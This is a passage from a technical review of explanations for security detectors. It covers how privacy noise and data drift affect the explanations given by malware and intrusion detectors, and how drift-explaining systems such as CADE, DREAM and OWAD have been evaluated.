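| Federated, noise on the model | 49.92% | 0.504 | 70% | 0.762 |

Adding noise to the model ruined it. The case for adding noise to the explanations is weaker than the table suggests, because the attack on the federated model was already close to chance accuracy. The researchers tested the attack on 1,200 explanations, so chance alone could move its accuracy by up to about 2.8 percentage points either way. Results in an earlier version of the experiment varied from 20% to 52% between runs, and the final figures come from a single run.

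The 80% overlap also probably doesn't describe individual explanations. The researchers capped the total length of each transaction's list of attributions at 0.8 and added noise in proportion to that cap divided by the privacy budget. If the scale was simply 0.8/1.2, the noise on each attribution has a standard deviation of about 0.94, more than the length of the whole list. In the flow record at the start of this section, this noise would turn the port's +0.31 negative about 31% of the time, so the port would seem to count against the alert. Averaging over thousands of transactions cancels most of the noise, and the leading features reappear. The noise may therefore be acceptable in a quarterly report on what drives fraud alerts, but it would badly mislead an auditor asking about one transaction.

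Differential privacy also makes explanations less stable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a differentially private explanation has to differ each time someone requests it. Averaging the results would undo the protection, because a user who requested the same explanation 100 times could cut the noise to a tenth. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) presents a method that reuses earlier private explanations, so that each new one uses less of the privacy budget.

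Adding the noise during training protects the training records but not the record being explained, and studies report different effects on faithfulness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work by Saifullah and colleagues that found severe deterioration across many kinds of model and data. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which explanations got worse as the privacy guarantee tightened. By contrast, *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found faithfulness mostly stable on datasets that included Adult and Hospital. The results may differ partly because the studies compare different things. An explanation can accurately describe a noisy model, even one that has become a poor detector, yet look nothing like the explanation of the original model.

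Noise in training doesn't always stop the leak either. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, it cut the share of members identified using SHAP values from 28.83% to 8.23%, but for LIME only from 21.52% to 18.47%. It also reduced the model's utility by 2.5% on traffic signs and 10% on CIFAR-10. These figures can't be transferred to a flow or malware detector. For a security team, the first decision is who will see the explanation. An analyst with access to the training records learns nothing new about them from an exact attribution, so noise makes sense mainly for explanations that go to customers, partners or the public.

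## Studies of explanations on time-ordered data

Disguise and privacy noise change an explanation when it is produced. Drift affects explanations later, and researchers can see this only if they keep their records in the order they arrived. Many studies instead shuffle the records and hold back a random fifth for testing, which puts old and new records in both the training and test sets.

If a flooding attack produces 10,000 flows in one hour, a random 80/20 split puts about 8,000 of them in the training set and 2,000 in the test set, so the detector is tested on an attack it has already seen. Accuracy is high, and SHAP lists much the same features for the test flows as for the training flows. Neither result shows how well the detector or its explanations will work on the later attacks that a company would face after installing it.

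### What a time-ordered test does

A time-ordered test trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, but splitting by date is not always enough. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 review of flow-based detectors, warns that scaling each column with statistics from the whole dataset leaks information from later records into training. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, add that harmless and malicious files in a test period should come from the same weeks. If they don't, a detector can score well by recognising a file's age, and a faithful explanation will list features that indicate its age, not whether it is malicious.

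The losses in such tests are large. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained an Android malware detector on one year of apps, and Alharbi and Syed report that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. Two newer benchmarks cover apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) has about a million apps, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) has 858,859. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, without retraining.

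| Benchmark | Same period as training | Nearer years | More distant years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| McNdroid, static features | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |

The first LAMDA figure is slightly inflated because the training and test periods overlapped. Haque and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 but kept the last month of each year for testing, so the model that classified apps from December 2013 had already learned from 2014. Scores declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again between 2023 and 2024.

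Nearly all of the loss came from missed malware. In LAMDA's most distant years, LightGBM missed 64.1% of malicious apps but wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless ones. Security tools usually attach explanations to alerts, and a missed app raises no alert. Analysts who judge a detector by the explanations they read would therefore see few signs that it was failing.

Overall scores can also hide drift. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) splits traffic from connected devices into three consecutive parts. From the first part to the last, the score for telling attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908, but the score for recognising reconnaissance, in which an intruder probes a network, fell from 0.458 to 0.093.

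A detector can also rank records fairly well and still miss most attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* replays 703,000 flows from one Friday in time order. The two stronger models caught few of the attacks, although they still had about an 85% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless flow. During a flood of attack traffic, they caught at most 0.5% of it. An attribution explains the score, not the alert threshold, so it could describe such a model correctly without showing that the threshold no longer works.

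### The same alert with a new top reason

An old baseline can change which feature ranks first, as well as inflate a single attribution. For example, suppose a linear detector has two features, A and B, whose attributions are again weight times difference from the average. Between January and June, the normal average of A rises from 2 to 5, perhaps because staff have started using a new backup service.

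| Feature | Weight | Value in the alert | January average | January attribution | June average | June attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The score is 4.5 in both months. With January's reference data, the base value is 1.3 and the top reason is A; with June's, they are 2.8 and B. Both lists add up correctly and are faithful to the detector. But an analyst who gets the January list in June will start with A, which is now close to normal, and may not get to B. A deletion test can't show which list to use, because each list passes when the replacement values are the averages behind that list.

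Refreshing the baseline can also hide an attack. If A rose because an intruder had been active since March, the June average would include the intruder's activity as part of normal behavior, and A, the best clue, would rank lower on the list. A team that also keeps the January baseline can see that A has changed and investigate why.

### Data, model or noise

If a detector's most important features differ between two months, the cause could be new data, a changed baseline, a retrained model or chance. Telling these causes apart takes several comparisons, each changing one thing.

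| Comparison | What stays fixed | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The same records, explained twice | Model, records, baseline | Randomness in the explanation method |
| Two random samples from one month | Model, baseline, month | Chance in which records were picked |
| Records from two different months | Model, baseline | Change in the data, plus chance |
| The same records with old and new reference data | Model, records | Movement of the baseline |
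| The same records before and after retraining | Records, baseline | Change in the model |

Even the last comparison needs a check, because Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining on identical data with a new random seed can change the ranking of correlated features.

The cleanest separation of data and retraining comes from payment fraud. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, used a synthetic set of card transactions dated from January 2019 to December 2020. One model learned from the first three months and then stayed fixed for the other 21, and another was retrained every month on all the data so far. For each month, Wu averaged the size of every feature's SHAP values, scaled the averages to sum to 1, and compared consecutive months using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

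$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}},\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two months' lists of importance, and the distance is 0 if they are identical.

| Set-up | All transactions | Fraud only | Highest-scoring 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Monthly retraining | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.061 |

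Retraining tripled the movement for all transactions and reordered the features more. The lowest Kendall correlation with the first month was 0.97 for the fixed model and 0.71 for the retrained one, meaning that about 98% and 86% of feature pairs kept their original order in those months. Wu used a version of TreeSHAP that takes its reference values from the trees themselves, so the fixed model also had a fixed baseline. Retraining changed both the model and the baseline, so the figures don't show how much of the effect came from each.

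Wu concludes that a chart of all transactions can look stable while the explanations for fraud change. That is plausible, but chance probably accounts for part of the difference between the two. When Wu increased the number of transactions explained each month from 1,000 to 2,000 to 5,000, the distance for all transactions fell from 0.017 to 0.012 to 0.009. Sampling noise alone would produce a similar decline, since it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The monthly fraud samples had only 258 to 592 cases. By the same rule, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.027 in a sample of 400, nearly half of the 0.057 that Wu measured for fraud. Wu reports no confidence bands.

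LAMDA offers the longest record of attributions in security, and the hardest to interpret. Haque and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, on a neural network with 4,561 yes-or-no features. They used 100 reference apps and 100 test apps per month, took the 100 most important features, and measured how far the lists for consecutive months differed:

$$d(T_1,T_2)=1-\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{|T_1\cup T_2|}$$

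The Jaccard distance between the top 100 features of neighbouring months stayed close to 0.9, which means they shared only about 18 features. Two random lists would share about two. On API Graph, an older set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, the distance was lower and declined over time.

Haque and colleagues interpret the LAMDA result as a change in the model's reasoning. They acknowledge that retraining, new data or attackers could each have caused it, but their design does not separate these causes or measure the noise in SHAP. Warnecke and colleagues found that most of SHAP's top Android features can change between repeated runs even without drift. Small reference samples add to this noise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) finds that SHAP rankings become more consistent with more reference records, and that ranks are least reliable for features of medium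 importance. A list of 100 features will include many of these.

The contrast with API Graph suggests that the 0.9 is not all noise, because Haque and colleagues explained both datasets in the same way. But the datasets may produce different amounts of noise. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes API Graph as having a more compact feature set than the type LAMDA uses, which gives a random method fewer features to shuffle. Explaining two separate samples of 100 apps from the same month would show how much of the 0.9 is noise.

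Labels also change over time. Haque and colleagues rechecked their malware labels and found that antivirus scanners now consider 5.2% of the malicious apps from 2017 harmless, compared with 0.05% of those from 2013. Retraining a model on revised labels can therefore change the explanations for its predictions, even though the apps have not changed.

Outside security, attributions can be much steadier. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that yearly lists of the ten most important features for predicting loan default differed by at most one feature (Jaccard similarity of at least 0.818).

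Whether attributions look steady also depends on what a study measures. Ozechi tracked how concentrated attributions were across four successive periods. In a model that was never retrained, the five highest-ranked features accounted for 18% of total attribution in the first period and 17% in the last. In retrained models, they accounted for 15% to 17%. Attributions therefore stayed about equally concentrated, but the five features themselves could have changed completely.

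### Which malware caused the drift

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, avoided several of these problems by using a simpler detector. They studied Android apps from 2014 to 2018, kept the harmless apps and the five largest of 177 malware families, and trained a linear model on the first six months. In such a model, a feature's attribution for an app is the feature's weight times its value. This calculation has no random step and its baseline is always zero, so if the same app's explanation changes, the model must have changed.

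To find out what the original model was missing, Chow and colleagues trained a separate "oracle" for each later month, using the original training data plus half of that month's apps. Both models then classified the other half. The oracle's lead in F1 grew fastest in months 25, 31 and 52, so the researchers checked which malware families the oracle caught and the original model missed in those months. The two that stood out were Dnotua, which was absent from the first six months, and Airpush, which the original model had trained on.

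They then compared the explanations of the two models for the Dnotua apps that only the oracle caught.

| Feature | Original model | Oracle | Share of Dnotua apps | Share of harmless apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address googletagmanager.com | 0.69 | 41.65 | 88.6% | 39.2% |
| Function startService | 0.61 | 33.97 | 88.0% | 6.1% |
| Entry in the app launcher | 13.31 | 3.61 | 100% | 99.4% |

Neither feature the oracle relied on is malicious. Google Tag Manager is a common advertising and tracking tool, and it appears slightly more often in harmless apps than in malware as a whole. The oracle had learned to recognise one malware family in one period. An analyst who treated googletagmanager.com as a sign of malware in another period would suspect two in five harmless apps.

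Chow and colleagues also tested their diagnosis, which few studies of explanations do. When they added Dnotua apps from months 31 to 36 to the original training data, the model detected much more of the later malware. Some drops in detection remained because Airpush was still changing. The improvement is good evidence that Dnotua's arrival caused much of the decline.

To study changes within families, they trained one detector per family on six months of its apps and tested it on later ones. The Revmob detector caught every later app in its family, the Airpush detector caught 51.4%, and the Kuguo detector caught 36.8%. Changes in the Airpush explanations are consistent with its detector missing many later apps. Only one of the top five features in month 1 was still in the top five in month 31, but four of the five in month 31 were still there in month 52.

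Such lists can mislead, as the Revmob results show. Revmob's top two features, both Revmob web addresses, were the same in months 1 and 31, but the other three had changed. The Jaccard distance between the two lists is 0.75, which would look like severe drift on a chart like LAMDA's, yet the detector had not missed any apps. Changes in the features that carry most of the weight matter more than the number of new names on the list.

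Harmless apps contributed little to the decline. An oracle trained on new malware alone did about as well as one that also saw new harmless apps. Alam and colleagues likewise found that malware drifted more than harmless apps in two Android datasets. In network traffic, by contrast, changes in harmless data can matter a great deal, because small ones have caused false alarms.

The method needs correct family labels for every month, which security teams rarely have in time, so it suits an investigation after the fact. Chow and colleagues also left out 172 smaller families. Using a neural network instead of the linear model would bring back the explanation method's own errors, and training an oracle for every month would take much more computation.

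### Comparing rules instead of attributions

Another way to keep the explanation method's errors out is to use a detector that people can read directly. Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and compared the rules they contained. They took the six largest malware families, from upatre with 25,296 files to berbew with 174,466, and limited each tree to six levels and ten features. They scored a feature's importance by how often it appears in the rules $R$, giving each rule the same total weight:

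$$s_i=\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\text{number of conditions in } r \text{ that use feature } i}{\text{number of conditions in } r}$$

If two of a rule's three conditions use the same feature, the rule adds 2/3 to that feature's score. Kalný and colleagues then correlated the scores from consecutive periods and checked whether a change in the rules was associated with a drop in accuracy in the next period.

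The link was clearest for trees that told two similar families apart in two-month periods. The stability of the rules had an average correlation of 0.419 with the change in accuracy, and the correlation was positive for all six families, from 0.09 for cosmu to 0.81 for expiro. The link was weak and inconsistent for trees that separated a family from harmless files. The total change in feature importance had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu. With two-week periods, the best average correlation was 0.109.

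EMBER2024 covers only 64 weeks, or about seven two-month periods, so each family's correlation probably rests on about six points. With so few, a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance. The correlation is positive in all six families, which is better evidence, but Kalný and colleagues tried many measures and set-ups, and this was the only one in which every result was positive. A sudden change in the rules could be a reason for a security team to check a detector, but the evidence doesn't support using it to predict a loss of accuracy.

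A small tree's rules can also change when only a few training files differ. Jurečková and Jureček (2026) checked for this in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*. They used RIPPER, an algorithm that learns short if-then rules, on six other families of Windows malware. To measure ordinary variation, they split each family's original files into random halves, learned rules from each half, and counted how often the two sets of rules disagreed about the same file. They then learned rules from altered versions of the files and counted how often these disagreed with the original rules.

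The altered files came from a program that changes malware until it gets past a detector, for example by adding harmless data or renaming sections of the file. For the Mokes family, the original and altered rules disagreed up to 15 times as much as the two random halves did. The difference was smallest for Makoob. Jurečková and Jureček set the alarm threshold halfway between the two average levels of disagreement and reported an accuracy of 92.08%, or 38 errors in 480 trials, 18 of them for the DCRat family.

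That accuracy is probably too optimistic for real use. The researchers calculated the threshold from the same kinds of comparison used to test it. They also kept only altered files that had escaped a detector, so every "evolved" family differed in a way that affected detection. Real families change more gradually and for other reasons, such as a new compiler. The comparison of random halves is still useful for real families, and the LAMDA and EMBER2024 studies lack it.

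A third approach measures change in the data alone, without a detector or an explanation method. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) checks which features are significantly associated with malware or with harmless files in the current training data, and whether each association still holds in the next month or quarter. A detector that depends on associations that have disappeared is relying on what the paper calls "stale cues". The approach examines features one at a time, so it would miss a pair of permissions that signals malware only in combination.

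### A planned test of faithfulness over time

These studies track whether explanations change, but not whether they become less faithful. Alharbi and Syed's November 2026 paper sets out a protocol for testing the latter, but reports no results.

The researchers plan to train detectors on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024's Windows files and test them on the last 12, with 45,000 files a week. They will compare TreeSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients with random attributions and with one fixed list of important features for every file. To measure faithfulness, they will delete the top features, or add them back, and track the detector's score. To measure stability, they will compare the top features across random seeds and after small changes to the input. They will test the hypothesis that faithfulness and stability are the same in the first and last test weeks. They will also split the same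 files randomly to measure how much a random split inflates the results.

Deletion results could fall even if the explanations were perfectly faithful. If new malware scores 0.3 where older malware scored 0.99, deleting features can lower the score by at most 0.3. Outdated replacement values could have a similar effect.

Finding no change would also be hard to interpret, because 12 weeks may be too short. Alharbi and Syed note that EMBER2024's creators found their LightGBM models resistant to several weeks of drift. If accuracy does not fall during the test weeks, the protocol tests drift alarms on BODMAS, an older set of Windows malware covering about a year. The protocol has no fallback dataset for the question about explanations.

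## Tests of systems that detect and explain drift

Tracking attributions from month to month can show that explanations change, but not what a security team should do about it. Several research groups have built systems that look for drift while a detector is in use and explain what they find. Such a system could detect a change, identify the features that changed, or help restore the detector so that its explanations are correct again. Success at one of these tasks does not prove success at the others, and most published tests concern detecting change.

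### CADE: finding a new malware family

CADE runs alongside a classifier that sorts malware into families. Yang and colleagues designed it mainly for new-class drift. CADE measures how far a new sample lies from every known family, because the classifier can be highly confident even about a sample from a family it has never seen.

Distances between raw records with more than a thousand features are close to meaningless, so CADE first trains a contrastive autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses each input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The contrastive part uses the family labels to move samples from the same family together and samples from different families apart. Training minimises

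$$\mathbb E_x\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x_i,x_j}\bigl[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\max(0,m-d_{ij})^2\bigr]$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the input $x$ as $\hat x$. In the second, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two compressed samples, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 if they don't. Yang and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 10 and the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. A same-family pair at distance 3 adds 9 to the bracket, so training pulls the pair together. A different-family pair at that distance adds 49, so training pushes the pair apart until the distance reaches 10. For Android apps, the encoder reduces 1,340 features to 7 numbers.

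The average position of a family's training samples is the family's centre. For a new sample at distance $d_i$ from the centre of family $i$, CADE computes

$$A_i=\frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of the family's own samples and $\mathrm{MAD}_i$ is their typical deviation from that median. If $A_i$ is above 3.5 for every family, the sample counts as drifting. Suppose a family has a median distance of 1.0 and a deviation of 0.2. A sample 1.9 away scores 4.5 and is an outlier. If the family were looser, with a deviation of 0.5, the same sample would score 1.8 and fit in. As written, the formula also flags samples unusually close to a centre, below 0.3 in the tight family. CADE ranks flagged samples by their distance from the nearest centre, so these would come last.

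Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android apps from eight families in the Drebin dataset and on 130,702 flows from IDS2018, which covered normal traffic and three attacks. In each round they left one family or attack out of training and checked whether CADE flagged it. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96 on both datasets. Transcend, an earlier system that compares the classifier's confidence in a new sample with its confidence in training samples, scored 0.80 on Drebin and 0.65 on IDS2018.

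These are the best scores an analyst could reach by reading down the ranked list and stopping at exactly the right point, which nobody knows in advance. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (Guldemir, 2025) later used the same eight Drebin families, with the same number of apps from each, and reports an overall F1 of only 0.62 for CADE. The lowest score, 0.38, came when the 132 FakeDoc apps were the unseen family. If CADE caught all of them, it must also have flagged about 430 of the 636 apps from familiar families. Using a fixed cut-off instead of the best stopping point could explain much of the gap.

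For a larger test, the security firm Blue Hexagon supplied 20,613 Windows malware samples from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020. Trained on the ten largest families, CADE reached an F1 of 0.95 on the following month's samples and found 153 of 160 unseen families. With 15 training families, F1 fell to 0.87. Yang and colleagues traced the decline to samples from known families that had drifted further than some samples from new ones. The drifted samples from known families count as false alarms in a test of new-class drift, although an analyst might well want to see them.

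In a brief experiment on within-class drift, a malware detector trained on Drebin scored an F1 of 0.70 on Marvin, a slightly newer set of Android apps. Adding 150 labelled apps chosen by CADE raised this to 0.92, compared with 0.74 for 150 apps chosen by Transcend. The chosen apps and the test apps came from random halves of the same set, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

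### Why CADE explains a distance

An ordinary explanation method would look for the features that push a sample across the boundary between "familiar" and "drifting". Yang and colleagues tried this and found that most drifting samples were too far from the boundary for it to work. Suppose the cut-off is 1.7 and a new app is 5.4 from the nearest centre. If no single change brings the distance below 5.0, the app is still classed as drifting whichever feature changes, so the method can't tell which features matter. The distance does change, falling by 0.4 for one feature and not at all for another.

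CADE therefore takes the training sample closest to the centre of the nearest family, $x_c$, and looks for a short list of features whose values, copied from $x_c$ into the new sample $x_t$, move it towards the centre:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb E_{m\sim p}\bigl\|h\bigl(x_t\odot(1-m)+x_c\odot m\bigr)-c\bigr\|_2+\lambda_1\bigl(\|m\|_1+\|m\|_2\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the encoder and $c$ is the centre. The mask $m$ is 1 for each feature to copy and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $p$ holds the probability of copying each feature. The last term keeps the list of features to copy short. CADE skips features on which the two samples agree. The list can include a feature that the new app lacks and the familiar one has, whereas a method that compares the new app with an all-zero input assigns no importance to a missing feature.

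Yang and colleagues tested the explanations with FakeDoc as the unseen Android family and infiltration as the unseen attack. The table gives the average distance from the nearest centre after copying the features that each method selected, so lower is better. COIN is an existing method for explaining outliers.

| Features changed | FakeDoc apps | Infiltration flows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.363 | 11.715 |
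| Random choice | 5.422 | 11.546 |
| Boundary-based explanation | 3.960 | 6.184 |
| COIN | 6.219 | 8.921 |
| CADE | 0.065 | 2.349 |

CADE had an advantage in this test because its explainer minimises the same distance that the test measures, using the same replacement values. A more independent check is whether the altered sample stops counting as drifting. For FakeDoc, 97.64% of the apps did with CADE, compared with none for the other methods. For infiltration, changing all the features that CADE named had this effect on only 1.41% of the flows, even though those features accounted for 80% of the distance.

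The lists cover a small share of the data's features but are still long to read, at about 45 features per app and 16 per flow. For one randomly chosen FakeDoc app, the nearest family was GingerMaster, and CADE picked 42 features. The app had 27 of them, many of which concern reading, writing and sending text messages. This fits outside reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid text services, but the list only shows how this app differs from GingerMaster. In the company data, CADE compared Tinba, a banking trojan, with the Wabot family and picked out the tool used to pack the file, among other features. The packer distinguishes those Tinba samples from Wabot but has nothing to do with stealing bank logins.

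### DREAM: the classifier's view and behaviour concepts

He, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *DREAM* that CADE trains its autoencoder separately from the classifier, so CADE can flag a change that doesn't affect the classifier and miss one that does.

They tested the objection on a malware detector, using 4,410 malicious and 43,641 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2020. They counted an app as drifting if the detector misclassified it, and measured AUC, the chance that a random misclassified app gets a higher drift score than a random correctly classified one. CADE averaged 0.645, no better than the detector's own confidence at 0.647. Its AUC was 0.739 for 2018 but 0.487 for 2020, slightly worse than guessing, so a drift detector can become outdated too. CADE is not mainly meant to detect this kind of drift, which occurs within a class. When whole malware families were new, CADE did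 about as well as DREAM on simple features such as permissions and function calls, but worse on more complex inputs such as raw instruction sequences.

DREAM keeps the contrastive autoencoder and adds two things. Some of the compressed numbers stand for behaviours, such as stealing information or remote control, and training teaches each one to signal whether its behaviour is present. The experiments used ten behaviours. DREAM also passes the rebuilt app $\hat x$ through the classifier $M$ and compares the result with the output for the original:

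$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rel}}=-\sum_{c}M(x)_c\log M(\hat x)_c$$

Suppose the classifier gives the original app probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two families. If the rebuilt app gets the same probabilities, the loss is 0.33. If it gets 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 1.47, which suggests that the compressed version has lost information the classifier relies on. When detecting drift, DREAM adds this loss to a measure of the classifier's uncertainty to get the drift score, without needing any training data. Averaged over three types of classifier, DREAM's AUC for detecting new families was 15.6% higher than CADE's on Drebin and 8.3% higher on MalRadar, a newer dataset.

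DREAM's explanations work like CADE's, except that they change behaviours instead of features. DREAM then decodes the changed behaviours back into an app's features to see how the classifier responds. He and colleagues scored the explanations in two ways. The first is the share of the distance to the reference app that the changes remove. The second, labelled "fit score" in the table, is the share of training apps from the predicted family that look at least as drifted as the altered app. Ordinary training apps would average about 0.5 on this score.

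| Method | Behaviours: fit score | Behaviours: distance removed | Features: fit score | Features: distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.144 | 0.225 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.328 | 0.228 | 0.355 |
| CADE's explainer | 0.351 | 0.787 | 0.173 | 0.974 |
| DREAM | 0.391 | 0.798 | 0.331 | 0.974 |

For features, CADE's explainer removed 97% of the distance but had a lower fit score than Integrated Gradients, which removed only 36%. A list of features can therefore account for almost all of the distance and still leave the app looking suspicious. He et al. prefer the fit score because it is tied to the classifier. But the score is defined with DREAM's measure of drift, which DREAM's explainer minimises, so this test favours DREAM much as CADE's own test favoured CADE. For behaviours, the gap between the two is small.

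Neither score measures whether the app has the behaviours named in the explanation. MalRadar's behaviour labels come from threat reports about whole families, so every app in a family has the same labels whatever its own code does. He and colleagues acknowledge that DREAM may assign the wrong behaviours to unfamiliar malware, and they expect analysts to correct the errors.

DREAM uses those corrections in retraining. An analyst can tell the system that an app belongs to the GhostCtrl family, which steals private data, sends messages, allows remote control and demands a ransom. DREAM then updates the classifier and the drift detector together. The table compares this with ordinary retraining on the same number of labelled apps. Both methods retrain a classifier that uses permissions and function calls to classify Drebin apps.

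| Apps labelled | F1, ordinary retraining | F1, DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.805 |
| 20 | 0.528 | 0.928 |
| 100 | 0.923 | 0.975 |

DREAM's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. It nearly disappears in the least favourable case, a classifier of MalRadar apps based on which software packages call each other, where 100 labels gave 0.839 instead of 0.821. DREAM also did better when 6% of 50 labels were wrong, with an F1 of 0.967 compared with 0.801 for ordinary retraining. These are strong results for the whole procedure, but they don't isolate the value of correcting explanations. DREAM also received behaviour labels in addition to family labels and trained two models together, and either could account for much of the gain.

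### Outside evidence about behaviour

A more independent check is *Explaining concept drift in Windows PE malware with integrated gradients and behavioral analysis* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026), a study that Alharbi and Syed summarise. It uses a triplet autoencoder, which learns from sets of three samples, two from one family and one from another, and places the matching pair closer together. DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, then helps to produce a drift score, and Integrated Gradients attributes that score to features of the file.

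In Guldemir's earlier paper, a detector of this kind reached an F1 of 0.81 on Drebin families, compared with 0.62 for CADE on the same families. Results on seven Windows families ranged from 0.51 for sfone to 0.99 for berbew, so a detector can have a good average and still do badly on some families.

The newer study used samples in time order from BenchMFC. *FARM* (2026), which adapts a classifier to new families from a few labels, describes BenchMFC as a collection of more than 223,000 samples from 526 families, gathered between 2012 and 2022. BenchMFC groups evolving families separately from new ones. *FARM* leaves out packed files because packing strongly affects drift.

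Guldemir and colleagues evaluated the explanations with a Drift Correction Rate, which assesses whether the named features are consistent with the detector's decision. They also used capa, a tool that identifies what a program can do, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to compare the files that the detector flagged as drifting with the other files. The two groups differed clearly for some families and less so for others. Because capa doesn't depend on the detector or on Integrated Gradients, a difference is good evidence that the drift involved behaviour and not just a change such as a new compiler. But the comparison is between groups of files, so it can't confirm that the features named for any one file are correct.

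### OWAD: when normal behaviour changes

Many intrusion detectors learn only from normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. A new attack does not make such a detector outdated, but a software update or a new device can. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built OWAD for this kind of drift. It works in four steps:

1. **Rescale the scores.** A detector may give nearly every record a normality score between 0.90 and 0.99. OWAD replaces each score with the share of known normal records that score no higher, so that 0.92 might become 0.2 and 0.99 might become 1.
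2. **Test for a shift.** It compares the spread of rescaled scores in old and new records. To judge whether the difference could be chance, it shuffles the two sets together many times and counts how often random groups differ as much.
3. **Select records.** It looks for a small number of new records that, together with the old records that still apply, reproduce the new spread of scores. Analysts label the selected new records and remove any attacks.
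4. **Update the detector.** It retrains on the selected records and penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for old records that still apply.

OWAD explains drift through the selection in step 3, which lists records that have become normal and records that no longer are. Han and colleagues judged this selection by how well a detector performed after retraining on it, with labels for at most 30% of the new data. On network traffic, OWAD's selection gave an AUC of 0.87 at the time of the update, compared with 0.82 for CADE's. Two periods later, the AUC was 0.74 for OWAD and 0.73 for CADE. On supercomputer logs, OWAD's selection gave an F1 of 0.50 two periods after the update, compared with 0.40 for the records the detector was least sure about. These tests measure whether the selected records are useful for retraining, not whether they reveal why normal behaviour changed.

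The selected records did help Han and colleagues describe the changes. In traffic from Kyoto University's honeypots (decoy machines exposed to attackers), UDP flows made up about 1% of the data from 2006 to 2010 and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. The researchers could not establish the cause because the public dataset does not record it.

OWAD was also tested on device logs from a Chinese power company over 18 weeks. The table gives the number of false alarms for three devices.

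| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD's update in week 9 still prevented more than 90% of the false alarms on devices B and C nine weeks later. This is some of the best evidence from a live system that a drift system can restore a detector's usefulness. OWAD found no significant shift for device A, although its false alarms rose more than fivefold from a low starting point.

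OWAD's test uses only scores, so it can miss a change that makes explanations outdated. For example, the linear detector described earlier adds 0.001 per packet and 0.01 per second. Suppose every normal flow once had 100 packets and lasted 50 seconds, and now has 450 packets and lasts 15 seconds. The score is 0.6 in both cases, so OWAD would raise no alarm. For a suspicious flow of 500 packets and 60 seconds, SHAP with the old reference data attributes 0.4 to the packets and 0.1 to the duration, while current data would give 0.05 and 0.45. A team that relied on the score alone would keep directing analysts to the packet count instead of the duration.

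### E2D2: using attributions as the alarm

A monitor that tracks attributions could catch this kind of change. In *E2D2*, Nugraha and Bauschert (2026) built one for intrusion detectors that learn from normal traffic. The detector is an autoencoder whose anomaly score is its error in reconstructing a flow. An explanation method such as Integrated Gradients attributes that error to 20 features.

E2D2 groups the flows into windows of 500 records, and each new window starts 250 records after the last. It summarises a window by the median attribution of each feature. The first five windows provide a benign reference. For feature $j$ in window $t$, the shift is

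$$z_t[j]=\frac{\mu_t[j]-\mu_0[j]}{\max(m_0[j],\,0.05)+10^{-8}}$$

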